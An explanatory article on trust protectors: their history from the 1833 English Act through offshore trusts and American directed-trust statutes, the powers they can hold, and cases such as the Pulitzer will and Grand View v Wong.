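# Trust protectors: living people with power to change a dead person's trust

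## What is a trust protector, and what problem does one solve?

A trust protector is a person who has powers over a trust but is not its trustee. Depending on what the trust's founder wrote, the protector may be able to replace the trustee, veto some of the trustee's decisions, move the trust to another jurisdiction or rewrite some of its terms. The role matters most after the founder's death, when the protector may be the only living person who can change the founder's instructions without asking a court.

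In a trust, one person owns and manages property for the good of another. The settlor creates the trust by putting in money, shares or land and writing the terms. The trustee, who can be a relative, a lawyer or a bank, becomes the legal owner of the property. The beneficiaries receive the income or, eventually, the property itself. Often one generation takes the income and the next takes whatever is left. The trust instrument, which contains the terms, may be a deed that the settlor signs while alive or part of a will.

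Legal ownership gives the trustee a great deal of power, so the law imposes a fiduciary duty to use it loyally and for the beneficiaries, without a conflict of interest or unauthorised profit. A court can remove a trustee who breaches this duty and make them pay for the loss.

Settlors can cancel some trusts, but not irrevocable ones. They accept that loss of control because an irrevocable trust can save tax or keep property away from creditors. A trust in a will is irrevocable because the settlor is dead before it begins. Many settlors also leave a letter of wishes, a non-binding note telling the trustee how they would like discretion to be used. The letter helps when the trustee has a choice to make, but not when the trust instrument contains a mandatory instruction that no longer makes sense.

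### The Pulitzer will

Joseph Pulitzer, the newspaper publisher, died in 1911 and left that kind of order. In a codicil (a later addition to a will) dated March 1909, he put the family's newspaper shares into a trust, with three sons as trustees. The sons could sell the shares in the St. Louis company, which published the *Post-Dispatch*, but could not under "any circumstances whatever" sell those in the Press Publishing Company, which published the New York *World* and its sister papers. He added that the sons and their descendants had a duty to preserve and perpetuate the *World*, "from motives higher than mere gain".

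The papers lost an average of about $812,000 a year from 1926 to 1930, and nearly $2 million in 1930, despite cutting costs by $1.25 million that year. By 1931 the company's remaining reserves could keep them in print for three months at most. The sons had a buyer and a contract dated January 31, 1931, and they asked the Surrogate's Court, the New York court that handles dead people's estates, whether they could go ahead with the sale.

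The sons' lawyers pointed out that the ban covered the shares, whereas this was a sale of the newspapers by the company. They also argued that Pulitzer's closing words about an "earnest wish" softened the ban. Foley (1931), in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, saw some support for these arguments but preferred to rule on broader ground. The judge held that a court of equity can rescue beneficiaries from the loss of a trust's main asset in an emergency, and that the law reads an implied power of sale into the will even where the settlor has prohibited a sale. A New York court had set a precedent in 1893 by letting executors sell shares in the *New York Times* although their owner, George Jones, had directed them not to.

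Foley reasoned that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been a fair income for the children and an intact inheritance for the grandchildren. He thought a man of such business ability could not have meant the papers to continue "from mere vanity" until they destroyed the estate. This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with a codicil that ranks the newspaper above gain and rules out a sale in every circumstance. Pulitzer might have agreed with the judge, or he might have spent the St. Louis money to keep the *World* running. Murphy's (2025) *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* uses the case to argue that the trustees and the court had to guess what he wanted.

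The rescue also had limits. Foley gave the trustees general authority to take part in a sale but refused to approve the contract or its price, because the Surrogate's Court had no jurisdiction over a company's internal affairs. The company then sold the newspapers, not the shares, and the *World* printed its last issue on February 27, 1931. Three years later the family was back in court over what remained of the plan. Foley (1934), in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, found that the sale had nullified Pulitzer's whole scheme for family control of the paper by selected male descendants: "Economic necessity destroyed Mr. Pulitzer's program". New York courts were still citing Foley's first ruling in 2016, in a case about a trustee who wanted to sell assets that the settlor had said to keep.

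### A living person written into the trust

A protector is one answer to this problem. The settlor cannot foresee everything, so the settlor gives power to act to someone who will be around to see what happens. Slides from a lecture at Stetson University quote the lawyer Philip Ruce, who calls the protector a "living embodiment" of a settlor who is usually dead.

If Pulitzer had appointed a trust protector with power to lift the ban on sale, his sons could have gone to that person when revenue began to decline, at least two years before the crash of 1929. They would not have needed to prove an emergency. The protector might have refused. A loyal old editor of the *World* and a cautious family banker would probably have read the same codicil differently, so the outcome would have depended more on which of them Pulitzer chose than on the wording.

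Mondaq's *Protector Powers Re-Examined* (2026) defines a protector as a person to whom the trust instrument gives specified powers over the trust's governance and administration. Pensions Barrister's *An interesting (but not important) trust case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, stressed that "protector" is not a term of art and that everything depends on the instrument. Two protectors may therefore have almost nothing in common except that neither is the trustee. Explanatory notes to the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law for American states, list "trust protector", "trust adviser" and "trust director" as common terms for a non-trustee with power over a trust. The notes, which appear in a bill before the Maine Legislature, accompany an Act that uses "trust director".

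For trusts that support disabled people, the Special Needs Alliance, a lawyers' group, suggests choosing as protector a relative who lacks the time to be a trustee, a professional fiduciary, an accountant, an attorney or a nonprofit organisation (*Trust Protectors for Special Needs Trusts*, 2024). In the foreign trusts that Americans set up from the 1980s, the protector was often a family friend, a lawyer or another close associate, according to an American Bar Association article (2017).

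A trustee owns the trust's property, invests it, keeps the accounts and makes the payments every year, while a protector normally owns none of the property and may have nothing to do for a decade. In *Trust Protectors*, a podcast from the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel (ACTEC), the Alabama lawyer Nancy Hughes describes the protector as a "handy person" who can fix a flawed trust. David Diamond, who works for a corporate trustee, adds that having a protector also suits trustees, who would rather someone else held certain powers, such as setting the pay of the trust's other advisers or moving the trust to another state.

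Lawyers disagree about when a protector owes the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty like a trustee's. Succession is also a problem, because a trust that lasts for generations will outlive any friend the settlor appoints as protector. Hughes therefore advises settlors to name successors or provide some other way to fill a vacancy. Otherwise the trust will eventually have no protector.

### A college that closes

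A protector is one of several ways to change a dead settlor's terms, and a hypothetical case helps compare them. A settlor leaves $10 million in trust. Under the instrument, the trustee must pay each of three grandchildren $100,000 a year "while enrolled at" a named college. Twelve years after the settlor's death, the college closes.

If the instruction is read literally, the trustee can now pay nobody, because nobody can enrol. The settlor may have wanted the grandchildren to get a degree, and named the college only because it was the obvious one. The settlor may instead have loved that college and wanted to send it students, or may have wanted to support the grandchildren only while they were studying. The wording fits all three aims. A trustee who simply starts paying for study somewhere else risks a claim from whoever is due to inherit the rest of the fund.

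The family could seek **a court order** changing the trust. Many American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances or inability to administer trust*, part of Maine's version, lets a court change a trust's terms if circumstances that the settlor did not anticipate have arisen and the change will further the trust's purposes. As far as practicable, the court must follow the settlor's "probable intention". Administrative terms, which govern how a trust is run, face an easier test: a court may change them if they have become impracticable or wasteful. The college clause is a dispositive term because it decides who receives money and when, so the family would have to meet the harder test. They would probably succeed, but someone must bring the case and pay for it, and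 a judge who never met the settlor must choose among the possible meanings.

Under the Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, a trust can be changed if all the beneficiaries consent and a court finds that the change is not inconsistent with a "material purpose" of the trust. If the settlor is alive and also consents, the change can override a material purpose, provided the court finds it to be in the beneficiaries' best interests. A court can also approve a change that some beneficiaries oppose if it would adequately protect them. Consent is hard to get because money paid to a grandchild reduces what is left for those who inherit later, and some of those may be children. In 1931, fourteen of the fifteen people in line for Pulitzer's newspaper trust were minors, and special guardians had to speak for them.

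Families can also sign a settlement without going to court, but the same limit applies. In ACTEC's *Trust Modification* (2026), the Delaware lawyer Amanda D'Arcy recounts a Pennsylvania case in which a family replaced a widow's need-based payments with a fixed 4% of the fund each year. Four years later, a trustee and two others who had signed the settlement challenged it. Although everyone had agreed to the settlement, the court found that it violated a material purpose of the trust and ended the settlement from the date of their petition.

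In **decanting**, the trustee moves the property out of the old trust and into a new one with different terms. In *Hodges v. Johnson* (2017), the New Hampshire Supreme Court traced this power to the trustee's discretion over distributions. A trustee who may pay money to or for a beneficiary may instead pay it into another trust. A trustee who must pay $100,000 if one condition is met may not have enough discretion to decant, although statutes differ from state to state. The trustee must also consider the beneficiaries' interests. The decantings in *Hodges* cut three people out of two trusts, and the courts held them void because, according to Justia's summary of the case, the trustees had not considered those people's interests at all. Krakoff's *Decanting and Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2025) describes *Wright v. McDonald*, in which a New Hampshire probate court undid a decanting that had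 added the settlor's second wife as a beneficiary at the expense of the settlor's sons. The court ordered the trustee responsible to pay $3.225 million.

With a **power of appointment**, the settlor gives someone the right to choose who will receive trust property, usually from within a fixed group. In other trusts under the same will, Pulitzer let each child decide by will which of his or her own descendants would inherit that child's share. In the college case, a person with such a power could send money straight to the grandchildren, or into a new trust with a better clause. Hughes likes to give this power to an unrelated outsider because the holder can in effect rewrite the whole trust and owes no fiduciary duty in doing so. That comes very close to a protector, but the Uniform Directed Trust Act distinguishes the two. A note at JD Supra explains that under the Act, a non-fiduciary power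 of appointment does not count as a power to direct a trust. The power of appointment has to be in the instrument from the beginning, so a settlor who did not see the need in time cannot add it later.

The same is true of a protector, so neither device helps a family whose settlor did not plan ahead. But a protector with power to amend this kind of term can fix it quickly, by replacing the name of the closed college with "any accredited college", signing the amendment and sending it to the trustee. No one has to sue, and the grandchildren need not bargain with the people who will inherit after them. A protector who knew the settlor may also be able to choose among the possible meanings based on conversations that a judge could not have heard.

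But a protector who dislikes one of the grandchildren could also try to use the same power to cut that grandchild out of the trust, and the settlor is no longer alive to object.

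## Where did protectors come from, and how common are they now?

As early as 1833, English law gave a protector of family land power over a dead person's plans, and Parliament barred the courts from restraining the protector. The modern role comes mostly from offshore trusts of the 1980s, and American states have since written it into their statutes.

### The protector of the settlement

Landed families in England used to tie up their estates for generations. A typical settlement gave the land to a father for life and then to his son as an "entail", an interest that passes down a line of descendants. If the line died out, the land went to whoever came next in the settlement. Sons often wanted to break the entail to sell or mortgage the land. Before 1833, their lawyers did this through "fines" and "recoveries", lawsuits that everyone involved knew were staged.

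The *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833* replaced the staged lawsuits with a deed. The holder of an entail could now dispose of the land free of any claim by his descendants or by anyone waiting behind them, including the King. But while an earlier interest such as the father's still existed, the son needed the consent of the "protector of the settlement" to do this fully. Section 22 normally made the owner of that earlier interest, here the father, the protector. Without his consent, the son could sell only a "base fee", which few buyers would pay much for because it ended when the son's line of descendants did. Under section 35, turning a base fee into full ownership later also required the protector's consent.

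Under section 32, a settlor who did not want the father as protector could instead appoint up to three living people, none of them foreigners, and arrange for their successors. If an appointed protector was a child, or nobody could tell whether the protector was still alive, section 33 gave the role to the Court of Chancery.

This looks a lot like the modern office, with an outsider picked by the settlor, a veto over changes to the plan, and some provision for a vacancy. But section 36 gave the protector "absolute discretion" over consent. The protector was not a trustee of that power, and no court of equity could restrain its use or treat consent as a breach of trust. Fathers used it for their own ends, typically by consenting only if the son agreed to resettle the land for another generation. Modern protectors usually check a trustee rather than an heir, and they often owe fiduciary duties.

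The 1833 Act is a precedent for the idea, but there is little sign that the modern office descends directly from it. The Privy Council's March 2026 judgment on protectors, *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026), begins its history of the office with offshore trusts. Briggs and Richards accept that some trusts in Britain had already given fiduciary powers to people who were not trustees, and cite a 1949 tax case about the Vestey family. Offshore drafters who had studied English property law may simply have remembered the word "protector" from the 1833 Act.

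### Advisers at home, protectors abroad

Meanwhile, American settlors had been giving outsiders a narrower job. Someone who left shares in a family company to a bank as trustee might not want the bank to run the company. The settlor could name an old business partner as "trust adviser", with power to direct how the bank voted the shares or whether it sold them. By 1959 the practice was familiar enough that the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, included a rule that a trustee had to follow such a direction unless it violated the trust's terms or the adviser's fiduciary duty.

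Advisers of this kind mostly took over part of the trustee's work and did not usually rewrite the trust. The official comment on the Uniform Trust Code of 2000 describes advisers as long established. It describes "trust protector" as a newer term from offshore practice for someone who usually has greater powers, sometimes including the power to amend or end the trust. McClintock, of the legal drafting company WealthCounsel, writes that both were once found only in offshore trusts that shield assets from creditors, which may be roughly right for protectors but is wrong for advisers.

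According to Briggs and Richards, practitioners agree that protectors have been common in offshore trusts since the mid to late 1980s. The judges explain that a settlor who creates a trust at home can pick trustees who know the family, or act as one, but in Bermuda the settlor normally has to use a local trust company that knows little about the family and may be thousands of miles away. A protector gives the trust someone closer who can say no to the trustee.

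In that case, for example, a family had been setting up trusts since the 1950s, some of which had no protector at first. In 1989 and 1990, Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of the trusts. The beneficiaries lived in England and hardly knew the new trustees. In early 1991 the family and its advisers started to discuss protectors, and over the following years they added protectors to nearly all the trusts under a scheme called "Operation Protector". The trustees then needed the protectors' consent to pay out any capital or to deal in certain shares, above all those in a company in which the trusts together had a large holding. By the time of the litigation, the trusts were worth billions of pounds.

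The family's protectors are two companies incorporated in Jersey rather than a trusted friend. *The role of protectors in offshore trusts*, an October 2025 note by the London law firm Farrer & Co, reports that corporate protectors are becoming more common in complex offshore family arrangements. A company does not die or lose capacity, which matters in a long-lasting trust. But it costs more, and its staff may know the family no better than the trustee does, which would largely remove the original reason for having a protector.

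Settlors worried about the beneficiaries as well as their distance from the trustee. In an ordinary trust the beneficiaries hold the trustee to account, but many settlors do not trust them to do it, because some are children or not yet born and others seem unreliable. Hofri-Winogradow (2015), in *The Stripping of the Trust*, argues that this distrust led to the creation of the protector, and adds that settlors often appoint themselves or a confidant. The two explanations are compatible, since a settlor who doubts both the trustee and the beneficiaries needs a third person to oversee the trust.

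Settlors' habit of appointing themselves as protectors also suggests that some want to give property away for tax or creditor purposes while keeping some control over it. In *Trust Proliferation* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2018), practitioners from around the world gave tax advantages as the main reason for using offshore trust law, followed by features unavailable elsewhere, such as stronger protection from creditors and more retained power for the settlor.

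### The American statutes

An American settlor could give powers to a protector without any statute, but lawyers had to guess how a court would treat the arrangement. A bank might refuse to serve as trustee if it feared liability for obeying someone else's bad instruction. Delaware passed a law on trust advisers in 1986, and South Dakota passed one covering protectors in 1997.

In 2000 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, addressed the subject in section 808 of its Uniform Trust Code. Kansas was the first state to enact the Code, in 2002. Section 808 concerns the "power to direct" a trustee. It does not contain the words "trust protector", but its official comment makes clear that it covers protectors. Under the section, anyone who holds such a power is presumed to be a fiduciary. Many states left the section out or rewrote it when they enacted the Code.

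In July 2017 the Uniform Law Commission approved a full replacement, the *Uniform Directed Trust Act*, which calls the protector a "trust director". Some specialists were underwhelmed. In 2019 the lawyer Wayne Reames welcomed a common starting point but thought the Act was arguably no great advance on the laws South Dakota and Alaska already had.

ACTEC's survey of state laws, in an updated version for a Stetson University conference in October 2024, sorts the fifty states like this:

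| Type of statute | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | 20 | California, Florida, Michigan |
| Section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code | 12 | Massachusetts, Minnesota, Ohio |
| The state's own law on directed trusts or protectors | 15 | Delaware, Nevada, South Dakota |
| No such statute | 3 | Louisiana, New York, Rhode Island |

The lack of a statute does not make protectors invalid. New York courts recognise them anyway.

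The figure of 20 is uncertain. McKay (2023), then chair of the District of Columbia's Uniform Law Commission, counted 16 states that had enacted the 2017 Act. *Directed Trusts*, a May 2026 note from the Michigan trust company Greenleaf Trust, gives 17, plus another 19 with "some version" of it. Its 17 include Tennessee, which the ACTEC list puts under section 808. The ACTEC list counts Texas as an adopter, but Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026) places the Texas rule on protectors in a single section of the state's own Trust Code.

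Counts of the states that have adopted the Uniform Directed Trust Act differ mostly because sources disagree about how closely a state must copy it. A fair range for 2026 is 17 to 20 states, plus the District of Columbia, where the D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Amendment Act of 2024* (2024) was due to take effect in March 2025. States are still adopting the Act, and Oklahoma's version took effect in November 2024 (Oklahoma Bar Journal, 2025). Whichever count is used, a large majority of states now have legislation that deals with protectors or people in similar roles.

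### Why states want the business

A settlor does not have to live in a state to use its trust law. A family in Ohio can usually appoint a trustee in South Dakota, choose South Dakota law and leave the money there for generations, paying fees to South Dakota firms. States therefore have a reason to offer whatever settlors and their lawyers like, including long-lasting trusts.

The rule against perpetuities traditionally limited how long a trust could last. In its classic form, it required an interest in a trust to become certain, if it ever would, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. In practice, this limited most family trusts to about a century. Many states have now abolished or greatly loosened the rule. Florida extended its limit to 360 years in 2001.

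Open Legal Blog Archive's *2021 legislative update backstories part 1* (2021) cites a study of federal banking data by two law professors, Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach. They found that by the end of 2003 about $100 billion in trust funds had moved to states that had abolished the rule, but only to those that did not also tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. Trustees' fees on that sum might come to $1 billion a year.

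States also began to compete for trusts through their directed trust laws. Greenleaf Trust describes "situs wars" in which states adjust even the uniform Act to attract trusts. Michigan, for example, accepts an organisation as trust director only if Michigan law permits it to exercise trust powers, while New Hampshire, South Dakota and Tennessee allow an ordinary company to serve. Delaware, Nevada, South Dakota and Alaska, the best-known destinations for trusts, have kept their own statutes, which many practitioners consider stronger or more flexible than the uniform Act.

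The states that win this competition may not gain much from it. *The Statutory Liberalization of Trust Law Across 152 Jurisdictions* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2020) scored trust statutes on how much freedom they gave settlors and trustees across 22 topics, including the treatment of protectors. American states took 17 of the top 20 places. New Hampshire, which tied with Tennessee for first, had passed a Trust Modernization and Competitiveness Act in 2006 and then amended its trust laws nearly a dozen times by 2017. A New Hampshire state representative complained that supporters had presented each change as the one that would make the industry succeed.

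Hofri-Winogradow then compared the American scores with tax and employment data, and found no effect on trustees' income per trust, professional fees, total trust income, or the number of firms, jobs and wages in the sector. This need not contradict the earlier study's $100 billion, which was a measure of assets, because a trust company can book large sums in a state without hiring many people there. Legislators who expected jobs seem to have been disappointed, but settlors can still use the laws they passed.

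### Long trusts need someone who can amend them

Joseph Pulitzer's instructions lasted twenty years before his sons had to go to court. A Florida trust created in 2001 could run until 2361. Its settlor cannot know what the tax code will be by then, and each generation of descendants will be further from anyone who remembers what the settlor wanted. Hofri-Winogradow (2017), in *The Demand for Fiduciary Services*, found that trusts drafted to last more than a century were fairly common, especially offshore, but that many were unlikely to survive that long. Even in a trust that lasts only fifty years, the instructions can stop fitting the circumstances before the trust ends.

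*When Is a Trust Protector a Fiduciary?* (Ausness 2014) attributes the growing popularity of protectors over the previous twenty years mainly to the flexibility they add, above all in long-term trusts. Competition between states adds to the demand. If Nevada passes a better law in 2040, a protector with power to change the trust's situs can move it there when the settlor no longer can. The trust may then have ties to several states with different rules. In July 2026 the Uniform Law Commission approved a model act on such conflicts of law, according to Stradley's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

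No protector serving today will be alive in 2361 either. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a new Delaware provision for filling a vacant trust office when the trust instrument has no workable way to fill it.

### How many trusts have one?

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how common protectors are, but practitioners' impressions are that their use is growing. McClintock wrote in 2016 that use in domestic American trusts had "increased dramatically" over a couple of decades. Chambers describes the appointment of protectors and advisers as "much more prevalent" in Texas since the law there changed. Farrer & Co thinks that offshore use "may" be rising. These practitioners draft many trusts, so their agreement is some evidence, but they also see the clients most likely to want a protector. Briggs and Richards say that protectors are common in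 offshore trusts and rare in trusts based in the United Kingdom.

The best surveys of trust practice are Hofri-Winogradow's. The 2017 study drew 409 usable responses from professionals in 82 jurisdictions, supplemented by interviews. It covered very long trusts, clauses excusing trustees from liability, protection from creditors and settlors' control. Summaries of this work report that clauses restricting what beneficiaries may know appear in about a quarter of family trusts, but they give no comparable figure for protectors. Because the respondents were professionals who serve trusts, even a precise figure from them would miss the trusts that families run without professional help. Hofri-Winogradow complained in 2018 that nobody knew how widely people used most of the recent innovations in trust law.

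American industry surveys do not show how common protectors are. For Bank of America's *Trends in Trust and Estate Planning* (2024), the magazine *Trusts & Estates* questioned 513 professionals in July 2024. Half recommended giving trustees discretion over distributions, and 16% recommended clauses that reward beneficiaries for good behaviour, but protectors do not appear among the provisions in the results. Only 6% often recommended Delaware trusts, which suggests that competition between states to attract trusts matters little to most clients. WealthCounsel's *Trusts & Estates Planning Trends* (2024) surveyed 172 people in trust and estate law practices that spring, but included no question about whether their trusts had protectors. Both samples consisted of people who chose to answer an emailed invitation.

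Public records are little help in counting protectors. Hofri-Winogradow notes that trustees filing the American income tax return for trusts report financial information, not personal details of settlors or beneficiaries. For a reliable count, a researcher would need a representative sample of trust instruments, most of which are kept in lawyers' files and family safes. The sample would show only how many protectors settlors had appointed. To learn how many had ever vetoed a payment or amended a term, the researcher would have to ask the trustees.

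## What can a protector change, and where does the power stop?

A protector can do only what the trust instrument allows, so a protector appointed without any listed powers has none. Section 6 of the Uniform Directed Trust Act gives a trust director no powers by default, according to the official comments reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019). State statutes mostly list powers that drafters can choose to include.

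The statutory lists of protector powers vary in length. The South Dakota Legislature's *Powers and discretions of trust protector* has 17 entries, while section 114.0031 of the Texas Legislature's *Property Code* has three. The Uniform Act does not list powers in its text, but the comment on section 6 gives examples of the powers its drafters had in mind.

| Power | South Dakota | Texas | Comment on the Uniform Act |
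|---|---|---|---|
| Amend administrative terms | For tax reasons, or to respond to new law | For tax reasons, or to help the trust run efficiently | "Modify" or "reform" the trust |
| Change beneficiaries' shares | Increase or decrease any beneficiary's interest | Not on the list | No separate entry from "modify" |
| Add beneficiaries | Only from a class that the instrument identifies | Not on the list | Not on the list |
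| Change situs or governing law | On the list | Not on the list | On the list |
| Remove and appoint trustees | On the list | On the list | Outside the Act |
| Veto the trustee's decisions | Covers distributions | In a separate subsection | Covers any power of the trustee |
| End the trust | On the list | Not on the list | On the list |

A state does not ban a power by leaving it off its list. The Texas statute gives a protector whatever authority the trust instrument grants, which "may include" the three listed powers, and teaching slides from UTCLE, which trains practising lawyers in Texas, call the list non-exclusive. A Texas settlor can therefore grant a power to change beneficiaries' shares, but the drafter has no statutory wording to copy.

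States also differ on implied powers. Under the Uniform Act, a director may take further steps that are "appropriate" to an express power, such as hiring a lawyer, recovering reasonable costs from the trust or suing a trustee who ignores a valid direction. Delaware allows no implied powers, as Greenleaf Trust points out, so a Delaware instrument needs to spell out even minor powers.

### What each power does

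Administrative terms, such as the rules on who may serve as trustee and how trustees invest, report and get paid, go out of date for ordinary reasons. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201702016* (2017), a decision by the US tax authority on one family's affairs, describes an old trust that relied on a law firm to supply new trustees. The firm had dissolved, so the family needed a settlement to replace the clause. A protector with power to amend administrative terms could have signed a new clause without changing any beneficiary's share.

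Dispositive amendments move money between people. If the trust instrument adopts South Dakota's wording, a protector may "increase or decrease the interests of any beneficiaries". The protector could, for example, cut one grandchild's $100,000 a year to $50,000 and leave the rest for someone else. The closest power on Texas's list is to expand or restrict a beneficiary's own power of appointment.

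Unless the trust instrument provides otherwise, the Uniform Act treats a non-trustee's power to choose who receives trust property as a power of appointment, which carries no fiduciary duties. A power to amend beneficiaries' shares is similar enough that it could be treated the same way, so a careful drafter states which kind of power it is.

Adding a beneficiary goes further, because it brings in someone with no previous claim. South Dakota limits the choice to a class of individuals or charities specified in the trust instrument. The settlor might list "spouses of my descendants" and let the protector decide decades later which spouses to include. According to *ACTEC 2014 Fall Meeting Musings* (Akers, 2014), Louisiana lets someone other than the settlor add or remove beneficiaries only if everyone affected is a descendant of the person holding the power. This makes a grandparent the natural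 holder and rules out the family lawyer. Protectors of offshore trusts often have power to direct or veto changes to the class of beneficiaries, according to Briggs and Richards.

A change of situs moves the trust's administration to another state or country. Governing law is separate, and a protector may have power to change either or both. Typically the protector appoints a trustee in the new place and signs a document naming it as the place of administration, and the old trustee hands over the property and records. Under section 3 of the Uniform Act, the choice is valid if a trustee or trust director lives or has their main business there, or if at least some of the administration happens there. A protector based in Nevada could therefore be enough to make Nevada a valid choice.

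The new state's directed-trust law then applies only to decisions made after the move. According to Greenleaf Trust, Michigan makes every trust director a fiduciary regardless of the trust instrument's terms, while Delaware lets the settlor decide. Moving a trust from Michigan to Delaware might therefore make a waiver of the protector's duties effective.

Tax can change as well. The comments on the Uniform Act mention that some states tax a trust's income if the trust has a fiduciary there. A protector could therefore make the trust's income taxable in one of those states just by retiring there. Moving the trust to a new state, however, does not give the protector every power on that state's list. If the trust instrument allows only a change of situs, the protector gains few new powers by moving the trust to South Dakota.

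Replacing a trustee changes who applies the trust's terms but not the terms themselves. The Uniform Act does not cover the power to do this, because settlors were granting it long before directed trusts became common. Under the older law that still governs the power, its holder needs no reason to remove a trustee unless the instrument requires one. The threat of removal may matter more than removal itself, since a trustee who wants to keep the fees has a reason to listen to the protector on other matters. Some settlors restrict the power. In the Bermuda litigation over "Operation Protector", the protectors could replace trustees only after an "emergency", although Briggs and Richards note that the protectors had absolute discretion to decide what counted as one.

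A veto does not change the instrument either. The trustee proposes a payment, asks the protector for consent and cannot pay without it. South Dakota's wording also lets a protector direct distributions, which is a much more active role. In Texas, a trustee is not liable for the resulting loss if the trustee asked for a required consent and did not get it, unless the trustee committed wilful misconduct or gross negligence. So if a grandchild misses a school term because the protector never answered the trustee's email, the grandchild probably has no claim against the trustee.

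When a trust ends, the trustee pays its debts and gives the remaining property to whoever is entitled to it under the trust instrument. In the college trust, the $10 million might go to the heirs who come after the grandchildren, and the grandchildren would lose all their future payments. A power to end a trust can therefore shift as much money as a power to change shares. A drafter who forbids the protector to change shares should think hard before leaving in the power to end the trust.

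### Amending the college clause

Suppose the settlor of the college trust let the protector amend any term to carry out the trust's purposes in changed circumstances. Each amendment must be in a signed document delivered to the trustee. In March, the college announces that it will close, and one of the grandchildren was due to start there in September.

Under the comments on the Uniform Act, a settlor can create a "springing" power, which the protector need consider only when a beneficiary asks. The protector then doesn't have to watch the trust for years, but relies on the beneficiaries to ask, so they must know that the protector exists.

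The protector then checks whether the power covers the change. Power over administrative terms would not be enough, because the college clause is dispositive. Texas's phrase about "efficient administration" would not cover the change either. Even South Dakota's long list does not clearly include a power to repair a condition that has become impossible. The closest is the power to increase or decrease interests, and a drafter who copied the list would have done better to add a sentence on obsolete conditions. If several protectors hold the power, the Uniform Act lets a majority decide unless the instrument sets another rule.

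The protector should also look for evidence, such as a letter of wishes, that shows whether the settlor cared more about the degree or this particular college.

The next step is a document that identifies the trust and the clause granting the power, quotes the old words, sets out the new ones and gives the date they take effect. Here the protector replaces the name of the college with "any accredited college". This removes a practical limit in the old clause, because a grandchild could now sign up for one cheap online course a year and collect $100,000 for it. Adding "full-time, for a degree" would prevent that, but would also impose a condition that the settlor never wrote. The protector has to choose between the two wordings, and would be wise to keep a note of the reasons.

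The comments give the example of an oral direction, which a trustee should not follow when the trust's terms require a written one.

The protector gives notice to the trustee and, ideally, to everyone whose money the change could affect. Under the Uniform Act, a trust director has the same disclosure duties as a trustee in a similar position, which can include telling beneficiaries in advance about a significant or sensitive step. The people who inherit after the grandchildren have the most reason to object, because if all three grandchildren spend four years at college, they will take $1.2 million out of the fund. At this stage, people can object by letter, and an objection may turn up evidence that the protector did not have.

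The trustee checks the signature, the form and the scope of the power, but need not decide whether the amendment is wise. Under section 9 of the Uniform Act, the trustee must take reasonable steps to carry out a valid amendment and then follow the new terms. The trustee should refuse an amendment that falls outside the protector's power, and must refuse if obeying would be wilful misconduct. A trustee with reasonable doubts can ask a court for instructions. In this case there is little to doubt, so the grandchild gets the money in September.

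An heir can still challenge the amendment, arguing that the settlor wanted to support one particular college and that the payments should have ended when it closed. The heir would probably lose, because the same grandchildren are receiving the same sum for the same activity and the protector has gained nothing. The result might be different if the settlor had left a letter of wishes expressing strong affection for the college.

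Suppose the protector amends the trust document so that the trustee must also pay $100,000 a year to the protector's own daughter while she is at college. Under South Dakota's wording the addition fails, because the daughter does not belong to any class of people in the document. But this settlor let the protector amend "any term", which, read literally, includes the list of beneficiaries.

The trustee has received a sensible change and an outrageous one in the same document. The Uniform Act forbids a trustee to comply "to the extent" that doing so would be wilful misconduct, which suggests the trustee could accept the new college wording and refuse to pay the daughter. Asking a court would be safer. Because of the proper purpose rule, the court would almost certainly reject the daughter's payment, even though the wording seems to permit it.

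### *Grand View* and the purpose of a power

The proper purpose rule applies when someone has used a power within its wording. The court asks what the power was for and whether the holder used it for that purpose. The leading recent authority is the Privy Council's judgment by Richards (2022) in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong*, on appeal from Bermuda. A trustee held the power in that case, but settlors sometimes give protectors a similar power.

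The money came from two brothers, YC Wang and YT Wang, who had built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest conglomerates. On 10 May 2001 they had two trusts set up in Bermuda. One, the Global Resource Trust, was for their children and later descendants, and soon held company shares worth about $90 million. The other, the Wang Family Trust, received shares worth about $567 million, to be used for charity and for the long-term success of the company. Despite its name, it could not pay the family anything.

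Clause 8 of the Global Resource Trust let its trustee add "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary and exclude any existing beneficiary. In 2005 the brothers decided to keep large personal shareholdings, which their children would inherit, and concluded that the children no longer needed a trust as well. The trustee was a company with five directors, four of them the brothers' children, and the directors agreed with the founders. In September 2005, without asking a court for approval, the trustee added the other trust's trustee as a beneficiary, excluded every descendant of both brothers, and transferred the entire fund.

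YC Wang's eldest son, Winston Wong, sued in 2018, after both brothers had died. By the time the case reached Bermuda's Court of Appeal, the shares transferred out of the family's trust were worth about $560 million. The first judge held the transfer void, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and in December 2022 the Privy Council restored the first judge's ruling.

Richards agreed with the trustee that the wording of clause 8 was wide enough to let it add another trustee and exclude anybody. But Richards read the deed as a whole and concluded that the trust was for the brothers' descendants, who were the only people the deed named and would also take whatever was left after 100 years. The purpose of clause 8 was therefore "to further the interests of the Beneficiaries, or one or more of them". A trustee could use it to add a widow, a stepchild or a charity to which a beneficiary owed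 a moral debt, or to exclude someone whose inclusion caused tax problems for the others. Removing the whole family to benefit a different trust was outside that purpose, so the transfer was void.

The trustee had a serious argument. A trust that may last a century needs room to adapt, and the brothers had chosen about the widest words available. They also supported the transfer, and if a power like this exists to carry out the founders' wishes, it is odd for a court to undo something they wanted.

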